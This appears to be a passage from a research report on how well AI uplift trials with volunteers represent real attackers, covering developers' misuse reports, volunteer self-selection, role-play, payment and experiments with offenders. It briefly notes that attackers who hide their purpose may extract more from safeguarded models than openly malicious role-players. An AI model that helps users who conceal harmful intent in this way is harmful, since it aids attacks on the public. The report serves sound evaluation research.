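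OpenAI's *Operation "ScopeCreep"* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who already understood the inner workings of Windows. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that threat actors were mostly adding AI to their existing methods rather than inventing new ones. People with existing methods were not beginners at the work they were doing.

Google has a somewhat wider view because it also investigates break-ins at other organisations. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) draws on those investigations and on misuse of Google's own model, Gemini. The people involved included a criminal planning a mass attack and groups linked to China and North Korea, according to Digital Watch's *Google warns adversaries are industrialising AI-enabled cyberattacks*. In September, Google described a suspected financially motivated attacker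 whose AI agents helped compromise thousands of credentials in under six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026).

Microsoft found in March 2026 that most malicious users wanted text, code or media, such as a convincing phishing message. These tasks are much more ordinary than those in most uplift trials. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* for 2026 warns that AI is making sophisticated attacks cheaper, but the published summary does not break down attackers by skill or background.

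### Individual suspects and armed groups

Police and courts find a different set of people, because an investigation can begin with a weapon, a victim or a tip. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research centre in The Hague, has identified at least eleven terrorist or extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. ICCT's *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026) opens with a teenager whom police arrested in Montreal in August on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police allege the teenager may have used AI in the planning, but few details are public.

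Individual offenders vary greatly in training. In 2024 a Tokyo court convicted a 25-year-old man with no background in computing who had used chatbots to create malware. Police in Las Vegas said a soldier in the US Army's special forces had used ChatGPT while preparing to blow up a vehicle outside a hotel on 1 January 2025. A study of novices would be much more relevant to the first man than to the second. Neither case shows what the offender could have done without AI.

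The best evidence about an armed group comes from 57 interviews that Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge University, conducted with 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the former members said that both main factions had set up specialist AI units. Foreign jihadists trained selected commanders, and 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools and had to send their questions to a commander or the unit.

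The factions staffed these units with trusted people, including bomb-makers, gun specialists and engineers, according to CounterVortex's *Nigerian jihadists turn to AI*. If Islamic State did the same, its many low-skilled recruits would not be the ones using AI. Participants in a trial meant to represent such a group should therefore resemble its chosen specialists rather than its average member.

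Former members said AI had made the group's explosives more powerful and its attacks better coordinated. They may have exaggerated or misremembered, and HSToday notes that the study doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities. They described only conventional uses of AI, though some were open to weapons that could cause mass casualties. Their accounts are still valuable because they don't depend on a developer having detected the group.

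### Who escapes notice

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* explains that the company finds suspicious users through automated tools, its enforcement staff, outside partners and public information. Each method is better at finding some people than others. Partners who track known hacking groups, for example, will tend to report those groups. A developer may never notice someone who asks a few harmless-looking questions or runs an openly downloadable model on a private computer.

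The biology cases are especially likely to overrepresent foreign scientists. Anthropic banned the accounts in both toxin cases for using Claude from countries it doesn't serve. An American scientist asking the same questions would not have broken that rule. Anthropic separately searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Such a search can't measure how often unaffiliated people seek similar help.

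Novices may also be missing because Anthropic's biology filters, which are meant to block help with known weapons, turn them away. A beginner who gives up after a refusal is unlikely to become a notable case. The company also regards openly stated malicious intent as a sign that someone isn't very sophisticated. The filters can stop such people early, while skilled users with a plausible scientific purpose continue long enough for investigators to study them.

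The cases a company publishes could give a distorted picture of who misuses its model. Suppose 900 novices and 100 professionals misuse a model, and the company investigates and publishes 1 per cent of the novices' cases and 20 per cent of the professionals'. Professionals would make up 10 per cent of the people misusing the model but 69 per cent of the published cases (20 of 29). Nobody knows the real detection rates, and for some kinds of misuse novices may be overrepresented instead, because careless novices are easier to catch.

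Counting accounts is also an unreliable way to count people. The Russian drone team had nine accounts, while the account behind the smallpox-related grant application served more than a dozen unrelated customers. The 832 banned accounts may therefore represent more or fewer than 832 people.

### How they compare with trial participants

Few of the people in developers' reports resemble the novices in most uplift trials.

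| People caught or identified | Closest trial participants | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists in state-linked research | Anthropic's doctoral-level biologists | Their own institutions and continuing research |
| Weapons engineers | None | Existing hardware and a continuing project |
| Professional hackers | Penetration testers in *Beyond Automation* | Real victims and many targets at once |
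| Computing students in an espionage group | Technical participants in Aguirre and colleagues' trial | Experienced colleagues, shared tools and AI agents |
| Boko Haram's AI units | None | Weapons experience, training and a chain of command |
| Untrained individuals | Students and other novices | Personal motives and no researchers to supply a task |

The reports are a good reason to run more trials with professionals, but not to stop testing novices. Novices may be using AI without being caught, and safeguards may be stopping others who would benefit from it. As with the organised groups that sought weapons in the past, student samples probably underestimate the success rate of the people in these reports, but could either overestimate or underestimate their uplift from AI.

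Most trials also give each participant a single target or project, so they don't measure much of what AI seems to offer professional hackers, which is the ability to attack more targets. If a hacker breaks into half of the targets they attempt, and AI lets them attempt 40 a month instead of four, the number of victims rises from two a month to 20. A trial that measured only the success rate would find no uplift, because the rate stays at 50 per cent.

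## Does volunteering select the wrong people?

Recruitment filters who takes part in a trial, much as detection filters which attackers appear in developers' reports. Volunteers are probably more capable than average, so trials are likely to overestimate how often other people with the same training would succeed. There is much less evidence that recruitment distorts uplift, although one trial with software developers is a worrying example.

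Few people complete every stage of volunteering for an experiment. *Is There Selection Bias in Laboratory Experiments?* (Cleave, Nikiforakis and Slonim, 2010) followed 1,173 students at the University of Melbourne. When tutors handed out a form in class, 74 per cent said they were interested in taking part in experiments. Some months later, only 24 per cent registered online, 14 per cent signed up for a session and 12 per cent attended.

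In the 1960s and 1970s, the psychologists Robert Rosenthal and Ralph Rosnow reviewed the early research on volunteers. They found that volunteers were on average better educated, more sociable and more interested in the topic of the study than other people. Volunteers also tended to score higher on intelligence tests and come from higher social classes. They had a greater need for approval, so some of them may work hard to please the researchers. According to *Personality vulnerabilities and adverse event reporting in phase 1 clinical studies*, Rosenthal and Rosnow also thought volunteers tended to be unconventional and to seek excitement.

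### Hearing about the study and having the time

Researchers who advertise through universities mostly reach educated people. Mailing flyers to people's homes doesn't solve this, at least in research on couples, where *Who Signs Up for Singlehood and Romantic Relationship Studies?* reports that people with more education and income are more likely to respond. Education should raise the success rate both with and without AI. It could raise or lower uplift, because educated volunteers have less to learn from a model but may ask it better questions.

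Hong and colleagues needed people for four hours every weekday, in the morning or the afternoon, from late June to late August. Those hours suit students on their summer break and rule out most people with daytime jobs, which favours younger people with less work experience and could lower the success rate on practical tasks. But the hours also suit the unemployed, who are over-represented among lone terrorists. It is unclear whether AI would help an experienced worker more or less than a student. A single-day trial should reduce this problem.

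### The subject and the pay

The wording of an advertisement can affect the kinds of personalities it attracts. The best-known test of this concerns the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, in which male students played guards and prisoners. The researchers stopped it after six days because some guards had become abusive, and many people took the abuse as proof that a bad situation can make ordinary people cruel. In *Let's Go Directly to Jail!*, a draft of *Revisiting the Stanford prison experiment* (2007), Carnahan and McFarland asked whether the student volunteers had been ordinary in the first place.

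Researchers placed advertisements in student newspapers in Kentucky and Tennessee, offering men 70 dollars a day for one to two weeks. One version advertised "a psychological study of prison life", and the other left out "of prison life". After screening, 30 volunteers remained for the prison study and 61 for the other. The prison volunteers scored higher on aggression, authoritarianism, narcissism, willingness to manipulate others and support for hierarchy between groups, and lower on empathy and altruism.

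The differences between the two groups were modest. On a five-point scale, the prison volunteers scored 0.68 points higher on aggression and 0.25 points lower on empathy, and they were near the middle of the scale on most measures. Using all seven traits, Carnahan and McFarland could identify which advertisement an applicant had answered for 80 per cent of applicants. Guessing that everyone had answered the general advertisement would have been right for 67 per cent.

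Applicants might have exaggerated their toughness to seem suitable for a prison study. To check, Carnahan and McFarland asked other students to imagine applying to one study or the other, and found no difference in their answers. A bigger weakness is that each advertisement initially ran at only three universities, with a different three for each, so differences between the universities may explain part of the result. The researchers also didn't run a prison simulation, so they can't say whether their volunteers would have behaved cruelly. After the original experimenters criticised the study, McFarland and Carnahan maintained in *A situation's first powers are attracting volunteers and selecting participants* (2009) that the prison experiment had not adequately considered self-selection.

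A Polish study, *Self-selection biases in psychological studies* (Kaźmierczak, Zajenkowska and colleagues, 2023), also found that the wording of advertisements matters. The researchers advertised interviews about ordinary life events, a recent crisis, or a crisis that had left the person in low spirits. They compared the 127 people who responded with 100 people they approached in local communities who had never applied to a paid psychological study.

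| Group | Average symptoms of personality disorders | Average antisocial symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis with low mood | 39.8 | 1.59 |
| Crisis | 31.0 | 1.32 |
| Ordinary life events | 26.5 | 0.80 |
| Never applied to a paid study | 20.3 | 0.80 |

The people who answered the most neutral advertisement had more symptoms overall than those who had never applied, but no more antisocial symptoms. An uplift trial advertised as a chance to learn laboratory skills may therefore attract different people from one whose advertisement mentions weapons. Aggression and low empathy don't obviously affect whether someone can grow cells or write a program, so this difference may matter little for either the success rate or uplift. Interest in the subject is more likely to matter, since interested people probably try harder and already know more.

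Offering pay attracts many more volunteers. Abeler and Nosenzo (2013), in *Self-selection into laboratory experiments*, randomly assigned 5,725 new students at the University of Nottingham to receive one of three emails inviting them to join a pool of participants. About 14 per cent signed up when the email mentioned payment, with or without an appeal to help research, compared with 5 per cent when it contained only the appeal. The researchers then invited the recruits to a laboratory and measured their generosity, cooperativeness and eagerness to please the experimenter. They found no significant differences between the email groups.

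This suggests that researchers can offer money without attracting a noticeably more selfish group. But Abeler and Nosenzo compared recruits only with other recruits, so their experiment can't show whether recruits resemble the students who ignored all three emails.

### When researchers measure everyone first

Cleave and colleagues could make that comparison because they had tested nearly all the students in class before inviting them to the laboratory. Some students chose between safer and riskier lotteries. Others played a trust game, in which one player can send money to a stranger, the experimenter triples it, and the stranger decides how much to return.

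| Measure | Students who came to the laboratory | All students tested | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of money returned | 22.8% | 25.9% | 0.19 |
| Amount sent (Australian dollars) | 6.13 | 8.13 | 0.02 |
| Lottery chosen (1 = safest, 6 = riskiest) | 3.40 | 3.64 | 0.26 |

Cleave and colleagues conclude that there was little selection on social or risk preferences. They regard the amount returned as the cleaner measure of concern for others, because the amount sent also depends on whether a player expects to get anything back. They did find an exception for risk, in that women who came to the laboratory were less cautious than women who didn't, while the reverse was true for men. Each comparison rests on only 58 to 75 laboratory participants, so the study could easily have missed modest differences.

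In *Selection into Experiments* (2019), Schulz, Sunde and colleagues used a similar design with two years' intake at a Swiss university. They tested 1,740 students in class, and about 12 per cent of them later took part in an experiment. Participants did not differ significantly from the rest in patience, overconfidence or willingness to take risks, but they scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether people stop to check an answer that seems obvious but is wrong. Participants also seemed less altruistic, but this difference was significant only after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

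These studies conflict with the prison study less than they seem to, because an invitation to unspecified paid experiments gives people little to react to except the money, whereas "prison life" appeals to some people and repels others. Most uplift trials have a specific topic and last longer than a typical economics experiment, so they probably select more strongly on interest and personality than the economics studies suggest.

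Reasoning ability is the trait that should concern uplift researchers most. In Hong and colleagues' cell-culture task, people in the control group who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed (odds ratio 1.95). The odds ratio in the AI group was similar (1.84) but not statistically significant on its own. The researchers found no sign that reasoning ability changed the effect of AI (*p* = 0.90), but a trial with 153 people could miss a moderate difference.

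If that result holds, a sample of unusually good reasoners would inflate the success rate in both groups but leave the odds ratio for AI about right. The uplift in percentage points could still be wrong. With an odds ratio of 2, AI would raise a success rate of 5 per cent by 4.5 points, but a rate of 50 per cent by 17 points.

### Screening and consent

Screening can remove the people who most resemble attackers. Carnahan and McFarland rejected 48 applicants, about a third, for reasons that included a criminal record, repeated fights or thefts, and mental health problems in the applicant or the family. The remaining prison volunteers were still more aggressive than the other volunteers, so screening people by asking about their past doesn't remove differences in personality.

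Laboratory trials have to screen for safety. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone who refused to follow the laboratory's rules or complete safety training. This favours careful people, who probably succeed more often at work that requires many exact steps. They may also gain more from a model's step-by-step instructions, or be more likely to follow wrong ones. Limits on previous experience instead lower the success rate, because by design they exclude the people most likely to succeed.

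People who pass screening can still refuse to take part. *The role of individual differences and attitude in willingness to participate* cites research in which perceived risk was the main reason people gave for not wanting to join clinical trials. It also cites research in which men were more willing than women to take part and saw less danger. Healthy people who volunteer to test new drugs tend to be less anxious and less inhibited than the general population. An uplift trial is usually much safer than a drug trial, so consent probably selects less strongly for boldness.

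Consent to random assignment may be a bigger problem, because volunteers have to accept that they might have to work without AI. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, had this problem when it measured how much AI speeds up experienced software developers. The developers submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided which ones they could do with AI. In the second round, which began in August 2025, more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from 150 to 50 dollars an hour.

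In that round, AI reduced task time by an estimated 18 per cent for the ten developers returning from the first study and 4 per cent for the 47 new ones. Both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR believes the true speed-up was probably larger, because the people and tasks that AI would have sped up most were missing. It bases this on surveys and interviews, and could not measure the speed-up among the developers who refused.

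This is the clearest sign that self-selection can distort the uplift estimate itself. Trials like Hong's assign each person to one group for the whole study, so participants can't hold back tasks, but METR expects this design to put off even more of the people who rely on AI. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone who refused random assignment. As more students use AI daily, those who would agree to spend eight weeks without it may become less typical, and trials may increasingly underestimate uplift for heavy users.

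### Staying to the end

People who do badly in experiments have a reason to stop taking part. Cleave and colleagues cite an auction experiment in which participants who had earned more were more likely to return for a second session. Schulz and colleagues found that students who took part repeatedly had been more patient and more overconfident from the start than those who took part once.

Few people dropped out of Hong and colleagues' study, and roughly the same number left each group. Even so, the cell-culture results look different when counting only the 128 people who met the attendance requirement. The last row of the table is the first row minus the second.

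| Participants | Succeeded with AI | Succeeded without AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned | 53 of 77 (69%) | 42 of 76 (55%) | 13.6 points |
| Met the attendance requirement | 51 of 64 (80%) | 40 of 64 (63%) | 17.2 points |
| Did not meet it | 2 of 13 (15%) | 2 of 12 (17%) | −1.3 points |

Counting only regular attenders raises both success rates and makes the uplift statistically significant (*p* = 0.025 instead of 0.059). The people who left weren't necessarily less able, since missing sessions makes failure more likely. The first row is better for estimating how often people who start such a project will finish it. It also keeps the full benefit of random assignment, which researchers partly lose when they drop people afterwards.

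### Attackers select themselves too

Attackers are not a random sample of the public either. Carnahan and McFarland cite the psychologist Ervin Staub, who reported that young men disposed to cruelty often chose to join groups such as the Nazi SS. Grievance, ideology or the prospect of money draws only a small minority of people to violence or crime. The relevant comparison for an uplift study is therefore between two self-selected groups, volunteers and attackers.

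| Stage | Trial volunteer | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | Sees an advertisement | Encounters a cause, a group or a personal enemy |
| Attraction | Pay, curiosity, wish to help research | Grievance, ideology, revenge, money |
| Admission | Meets the researchers' entry rules | Wins a group's trust, or needs nobody's approval if alone |
| Commitment | Accepts the study's rules and random assignment | Accepts the risk of prison or death |
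| Staying | Keeps attending | Doesn't give up and isn't caught |

Some of these filters may make volunteers more like malicious actors. Paid volunteers may be slightly less generous than their classmates, and an advertisement about violence could attract more aggressive people. But a small difference on a personality scale is very far from a willingness to kill. Other filters make the two groups less alike. Lone terrorists tend to have poor self-control and are more likely than the public to have a criminal record, while a long trial favours people who turn up on time and follow rules. Volunteers in such a trial may therefore succeed more often than a typical lone terrorist with the same education. The comparison is less clear for organised groups, which can choose their most reliable members for technical work.

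Random assignment can't remove these differences, because it only makes the groups within a trial alike. Cleave and colleagues explain that a trial's result extends to other people only if those people would respond to the treatment as the participants did.

Suppose AI raises the success rate of patient people by 20 percentage points and does not help impatient people. If 80 per cent of the volunteers are patient, a perfectly run trial will measure an average uplift of 16 points. If only 30 per cent of attackers are patient, their average uplift will be 6 points. Recruiting ten times as many volunteers in the same way would make the estimate of 16 more precise but bring it no closer to 6. Researchers could reweight the results to match the attackers, but only if they had measured patience in the volunteers and knew how common it was among attackers.

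## Does it matter that participants mean no harm?

Participants' lack of malice probably matters less for the technical work than for choosing a target, hiding the activity and living with the risk of arrest. Attackers have to do all of these, while volunteers in most trials do none of them. For tasks that require secrecy, trials therefore probably overestimate how often attackers with the same training would succeed. An attacker may care far more about the result than a volunteer does, but research on payment suggests that extra motivation often does little to improve skilled work.

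### Six effects of intent

Intent could change performance in at least six ways, and they don't all favour the same side.

| What intent affects | Typical volunteer | Typical attacker | Who has the advantage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of goal | Works on a fixed task | Can pick an easier goal or change plans | Attacker |
| Effort | Works for pay or out of interest | May care intensely about the result | Attacker, where effort helps |
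| Rule-breaking and deception | Mostly obeys the study's rules | Can lie, steal or get forbidden help | Attacker |
| Secrecy | Has nothing to hide | Must hide purchases, work and purpose | Volunteer |
| Fear | Risks very little | Risks prison, injury or death | Usually the volunteer |
| Moral reluctance | May hold back if a task seems harmful | Has overcome most scruples | Attacker, but only on tasks that seem harmful |

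Attackers can choose a goal that suits their abilities. The Islamic State cell in Sydney switched between a chemical attack and a bomb, whereas a volunteer who can't complete the set task is counted as a failure. A trial can therefore underestimate how often attackers would cause some harm, even if it overestimates how often they would complete the set task. Romero-Severson and colleagues point out that someone who wants to cause a public disturbance could succeed with a much poorer product than someone who wants to harm particular people. AI might also help an attacker choose a more achievable goal, and a trial with a fixed task doesn't measure that part of uplift.

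Most volunteers in the trial by Hong and colleagues attended almost every session, which suggests that their effort was not half-hearted. In the cell-culture task, those who used the AI models more heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed (odds ratio 1.39, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73). However, the interval includes a sizeable benefit, and some people may have used AI heavily because they were struggling.

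Some volunteers break rules too. Four of the 76 people in Hong's control group admitted occasionally using AI for help. Leaving them out didn't change the conclusions, but more widespread cheating would have made the uplift look smaller than it was. Attackers can go much further, for example by deceiving a supplier or paying an expert for advice. This should raise their success rate with or without AI. Their uplift might be smaller if the expert tells them what they would have learned from a model, or larger if they are better than volunteers at tricking a model into helping.

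The volunteers' biggest advantage over malicious actors is probably that they don't need to work in secret. Hong's participants picked their materials from a spreadsheet and worked openly in a laboratory that someone else had equipped. The invented figures below show what could happen if an attacker also had to obtain supplies without being noticed. In this example, 30 per cent of attackers are assumed to manage this without AI, and their chance of doing so is assumed to be unrelated to their chance of completing the technical work.

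| Situation | Success rate without AI | Success rate with AI | Uplift as a difference | Uplift as a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical work only, as in a trial | 10% | 20% | 10 points | 2 |
| Supplies needed in secret, AI no help with this | 3% | 6% | 3 points | 2 |
| Supplies needed in secret, AI raises 30% to 45% | 3% | 9% | 6 points | 3 |

The trial overestimates the success rate whether or not AI helps with the secret part. Its uplift ratio is correct if AI doesn't help with that part and too low if it does. Secrecy also stops attackers from asking teachers or colleagues for help. That could make a chatbot more useful to them than to a student who can ask a friend, although Hong's volunteers also couldn't get outside help during sessions.

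Fear could make an attacker more careful or more prone to mistakes. The available experiments mostly test whether people commit a crime at all, not how well they do it. In *Deterrence Works for Criminals*, the possibility of punishment deterred inmates of a German prison from stealing when they had the chance. In *Mere presence of informal guardians deters burglars* (van Sintemaartensdijk, van Gelder and colleagues, 2020), 181 jailed burglars and 172 university students looked for targets in a virtual neighbourhood. As the title indicates, the mere presence of ordinary people deterred burglars. Fear may therefore reduce the number of attackers, which trials don't measure, more than it reduces their skill.

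Moral reluctance matters mainly when the task looks harmful. A volunteer may put little thought into a plan for mass murder but has no reason to hold back when growing harmless cells. If reluctant volunteers ignore a model's most dangerous suggestions, a trial based on attack plans could underestimate both the success rate with AI and the uplift. Attackers can have scruples too, but those who are already preparing an attack have presumably set most of them aside.

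### Role-play

Researchers often try to make up for missing intent by asking volunteers to play attackers. Gupta and colleagues gave each participant an invented extremist's life story. In *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025), 61 people who had taken a cybersecurity skills test had two days to break into a small business's practice network and copy valuable data. Such instructions give volunteers an attacker's goal, and pretending may also reduce their moral reluctance, since nobody will get hurt.

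People who pretend to want something are unlikely to try as hard as people who really want it. The economist Vernon Smith warned in 1976 that the motives people adopt in role-play are likely to be "weak, erratic" and easily outweighed by the trouble of acting on them. *The effects of financial incentives in experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) quotes his warning in its review of what happens when researchers pay people for good performance.

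Their review also shows that people often say they would do things they don't do when the choice is real. In one experiment, 31 per cent of participants said they would buy a product such as a juicer or a calculator, but only 9 per cent bought one when they had to pay. People also tend to overstate their generosity and their willingness to take risks. A volunteer's attack plan may therefore be bolder than anything the volunteer would carry out, so experts who rate such plans should not treat boldness as a sign of ability.

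Role-play can also make people behave less like competent attackers. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) told hackathon participants to enter clearly malicious requests, which the model with safeguards usually refused. A real attacker would have good reason to hide their purpose, so the exercise may underestimate how much a safeguarded model would reveal to someone more careful.

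### Payment

Paying volunteers for success gives them a reason to care about the result. Many researchers who study how people make decisions with AI already do this. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviewed 97 papers in this field and found that 36 mentioned using incentives for a specific purpose, such as motivating participants or simulating real-life stakes. It adds that the practice raises questions about whether the findings apply outside the experiment.

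Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that researchers could pay participants to imitate a malicious actor's motivation, but warn that pay might attract people who care mainly about the money and therefore approach the task differently. They add that pay must not be so high that it pressures people into taking part or leaves them feeling indebted to the researchers. A sum that made someone as determined as a fanatic would almost certainly be coercive, so researchers could not use the most realistic version of this approach.

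Existing uplift trials have mostly not tested the idea. The bonus in Hong's trial seems to have rewarded people for staying to the end, not for succeeding in the laboratory, and most of the staff in the trial by Zhang and colleagues could not earn a bonus.

Camerer and Hogarth reviewed 74 experiments that compared people paid nothing, a little or a lot for their performance. Payment most commonly had no effect on average performance, although it often made people's results less variable. Going from no payment to a small one made a difference more often than going from a small payment to a large one.

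The effect depended heavily on the task. In one experiment, people studied a list of 28 accounting checks. Those who earned money for correct answers later recalled an average of 12.0, compared with 9.8 for those who received a flat fee. But when they only had to recognise the checks on a new list, the two groups scored almost the same, at 16.3 and 15.8. Trying harder helps people search their memory but adds little when they can see the answer.

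Payment can make people worse at solving problems. In a 1962 experiment that Camerer and Hogarth describe, Sam Glucksberg offered some participants prizes for speed. On an easy problem, the prizes cut the average time from 5.0 to 3.7 minutes. On a harder problem that required an unusual idea, the prizes raised it from 7.4 to 11.1 minutes. Camerer and Hogarth suggest that people who try very hard may fixate on the obvious approach.

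Skill can matter as much as payment, since effort helps only if people have the right knowledge and methods for the task. Camerer and Hogarth cite an estimate that, in one kind of auction, one session of experience moved bids closer to the theoretical prediction by about as much as a tenfold increase in payment.

Motivation can affect uplift. Suppose a highly motivated novice keeps failing because they don't know which materials to use. Once they get the answer from a model, their effort starts to produce results, whereas a bored volunteer might get the same answer and still not finish. In that case, AI would help a determined attacker more than it helped the volunteer, even if the two would have done equally badly without it. But AI could help the attacker less than the volunteer if the attacker would have found the answer anyway. Researchers could test this by randomly varying both payment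 and access to AI.

Camerer and Hogarth mainly included studies they already knew about, so their count could be unrepresentative. A later, more systematic review had similar results. In *Financial Incentives and Performance*, Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022) collected 1,568 estimates from 44 economics studies and corrected for the tendency of journals and researchers to favour positive results. After the correction, the effect of payment was close to zero in experiments outside the laboratory and weakly positive in laboratory experiments, with a partial correlation of 0.07 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.14). In the laboratory, payment therefore accounted for about half of one per cent (0.07 squared) of the variation in performance that other factors left unexplained.

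These reviews make it less likely that volunteers fail at technical work only because they aren't trying. Camerer and Hogarth point out that people who volunteer for experiments are usually motivated already, so paying them may add little motivation. But hatred or religious conviction may not motivate people the way a cash bonus does, and no ethical experiment can offer stakes comparable to an attacker's. Most experiments are also too short for people to gain much skill. Motivation may matter far more over several years, if it leads someone to take a relevant degree or keep practising.

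### Experiments with offenders

Researchers can recruit burglars, though not terrorists. *Learning on the job* (Nee, van Gelder and colleagues, 2019) compared 56 experienced burglars in British prisons with 50 prisoners who had committed other crimes and 55 people with no known history of offending, recruited through job centres and community centres. The three groups were similar in age, ethnicity, income and type of job, although the prisoners had fewer qualifications. The researchers asked everyone to burgle a house in a virtual neighbourhood, and told them to treat it as a real burglary and remember that the police might arrive.

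| Average or share | Burglars | Other offenders | Non-offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance covered before entering a house | 115 m | 95 m | 80 m |
| Chose a house at the end of the row | 73% | 44% | 49% |
| Entered from the back | 52% | 38% | 31% |
| Items taken | 15 | 17 | 20 |
| Value of items taken | €2,571 | €2,597 | €2,927 |
| Discomfort (1 = none, 10 = complete) | 5.2 | 4.7 | 2.5 |

The burglars explored more of the neighbourhood than the non-offenders in the same time and were more likely to choose a house that was easy to enter and leave. They took fewer items, and their haul weighed about a quarter less. About 15 burglars found the most valuable small objects, which were well hidden, compared with six non-offenders. The evidence for a difference in entering from the back is weaker than it looks, because Nee and colleagues report a *p*-value of 0.04 but their test statistic corresponds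 to about 0.07.

However, the value of the haul did not differ statistically significantly between the burglars and the non-offenders. Non-offenders took televisions and computers, which would be hard to carry down a real street. A study that measured only the value of the haul would have found no advantage for the experts. Uplift trials can have the same problem if their measure of success leaves out the difficulties that experienced offenders have learned to avoid.

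The other offenders are the most informative group, because they had been willing to break the law but had no experience of burglary. They were no more likely than non-offenders to choose a house at the end of the row, and did not differ significantly from them on most other measures. This suggests that the burglars' advantage came mainly from practice and not from a criminal character. Nee and colleagues also describe earlier research in which burglars were best at remembering relevant details in photographs of houses, followed by other offenders, police officers and then students.

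The study may exaggerate the burglars' expertise because the researchers classified people as experts partly by what they said during the virtual burglary and in the interview afterwards. Someone who had committed many burglaries but showed little knowledge was less likely to be classed as an expert.

Both groups of prisoners felt more uncomfortable than the non-offenders during the exercise. Nee and colleagues think it reminded prisoners of real crimes, while non-offenders experienced it as a harmless task. If so, the same role-play instructions can put offenders and ordinary volunteers in quite different states of mind.

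### Cooperation and generosity

A group of attackers has to cooperate, so it would matter if people who break the law were unusually selfish or disloyal. Khadjavi and Lange (2013), in *Prisoners and their dilemma*, tested this with female inmates and female students in Germany. In their game, two players each choose to cooperate with the other or betray her. Each player earns seven points if both cooperate and three if both betray. If only one betrays, she earns nine and the other earns one.

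When players in a prisoner's dilemma game chose at the same time, 55 per cent of the inmates cooperated, compared with 37 per cent of the students, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Economists finally test prisoner's dilemma on prisoners* (2013). But when one player moved first and her partner saw that choice before responding, 63 per cent of the students who moved first cooperated, while the inmates' rate hardly changed. Which group cooperated more therefore depended on the rules of the game. The inmates may also have cooperated because of their surroundings rather than their character, since they could expect to meet the other players again in prison.

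*An experimental study of prosocial motivation among criminals* (Birkeland, Cappelen and colleagues, 2013) compared the generosity of 187 male prisoners in Norway with that of 173 men from the general population. Each man received a sum of money, usually 1,000 kroner (about 175 dollars), and could share it with an anonymous stranger. The prisoners gave away 37 per cent on average when the stranger was another prisoner and 34 per cent when he was not. The other men gave similar amounts.

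More than 90 per cent of the invited prisoners took part, so self-selection is unlikely to explain the result. Prison life could have influenced it, but Birkeland and colleagues found much the same in an online experiment in Denmark, which they linked to official criminal records. People who had ever been sentenced to prison gave 31 per cent, and everyone else gave 34 per cent. The difference was not significant, though only 34 participants had been sentenced to prison. A smaller study, *Altruism Behind Bars* (Gummerum and Hanoch, 2012), found that 50 male inmates shared more than a comparison group of 50 people of similar age.

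### From burglars to mass killers

Ordinary offenders are a poor guide to the motives of people who seek weapons that could kill thousands. The most common crimes among Birkeland's prisoners were burglary, theft, drug offences and violence, and a burglar can want to steal without wanting anyone to die. Birkeland and colleagues warn that people may behave differently in other situations, and someone who shares money fairly with a stranger might still commit a serious crime. We can also learn almost nothing from prisoners' averages about a tiny minority with extreme aims.

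The findings on cooperation apply somewhat better to malicious actors. They show that a history of crime doesn't prevent people from working together, which is consistent with the fact that most weapons plots involved organisations. Researchers therefore shouldn't assume that a team of student volunteers would cooperate better than a team of attackers. A shared ideology could make the attackers more loyal to each other, but fear of informers could make them less trusting.

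Findings about burglars' skill apply best to crimes that people can practise. Four of the burglars in the virtual neighbourhood estimated that they had committed about two burglaries a week for ten years, or roughly a thousand each. A professional hacker can gain similar experience, but someone who seeks a biological weapon will rarely have made one before. Any relevant skill is more likely to come from legitimate work, as it did for al-Qaeda's microbiologist. In technical ability, a student may therefore be a better stand-in for an untrained plotter than for an experienced hacker.

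Volunteer and student samples probably best match the private criminals who make up most of the lone individuals in Binder's database, though murdering a relative is very different from stealing a laptop.

None of these experiments with offenders gave participants access to AI, so they provide no direct evidence about uplift. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of AI models, notes that uplift could depend on many characteristics of the user and that researchers don't yet fully understand how. Experienced offenders may have less to learn from a model, but they may also get more uplift from it because they can tell which of its suggestions would work outside the laboratory.

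## Would real attackers try longer and take more risks?

A few attackers have worked for years, far longer than any uplift trial, but most people who start preparing an attack probably stop within months. Trials are therefore likely to underestimate the success rate of the most persistent attackers. The effect on uplift is less obvious, because repeated attempts can shrink the ratio between success rates with and without assistance while widening the gap in percentage points. The evidence on risk-taking is mixed. Offenders seem more willing than students to gamble on escaping punishment, but terrorist groups usually choose weapons they already know how to use.

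### Weeks and years

The trial by Hong and colleagues is the longest laboratory trial of its kind. Its sessions add up to 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work, and participants could not study between them. Most other trials give people only a few hours for each task. The researchers released the tasks at different times and let participants start one core task only after finishing another, so people had less than eight weeks for the later work.

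Ted Kaczynski sent or planted bombs in the United States from 1978 to 1995, and more than seven years passed before one of them killed anyone. Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in July 2011, claimed to have started planning in 2002. He may have exaggerated, but his practical preparations alone took well over a year. Someone who spends 20 hours a week on a project for two years puts in about 2,080 hours, 13 times the hours offered in Hong's trial.

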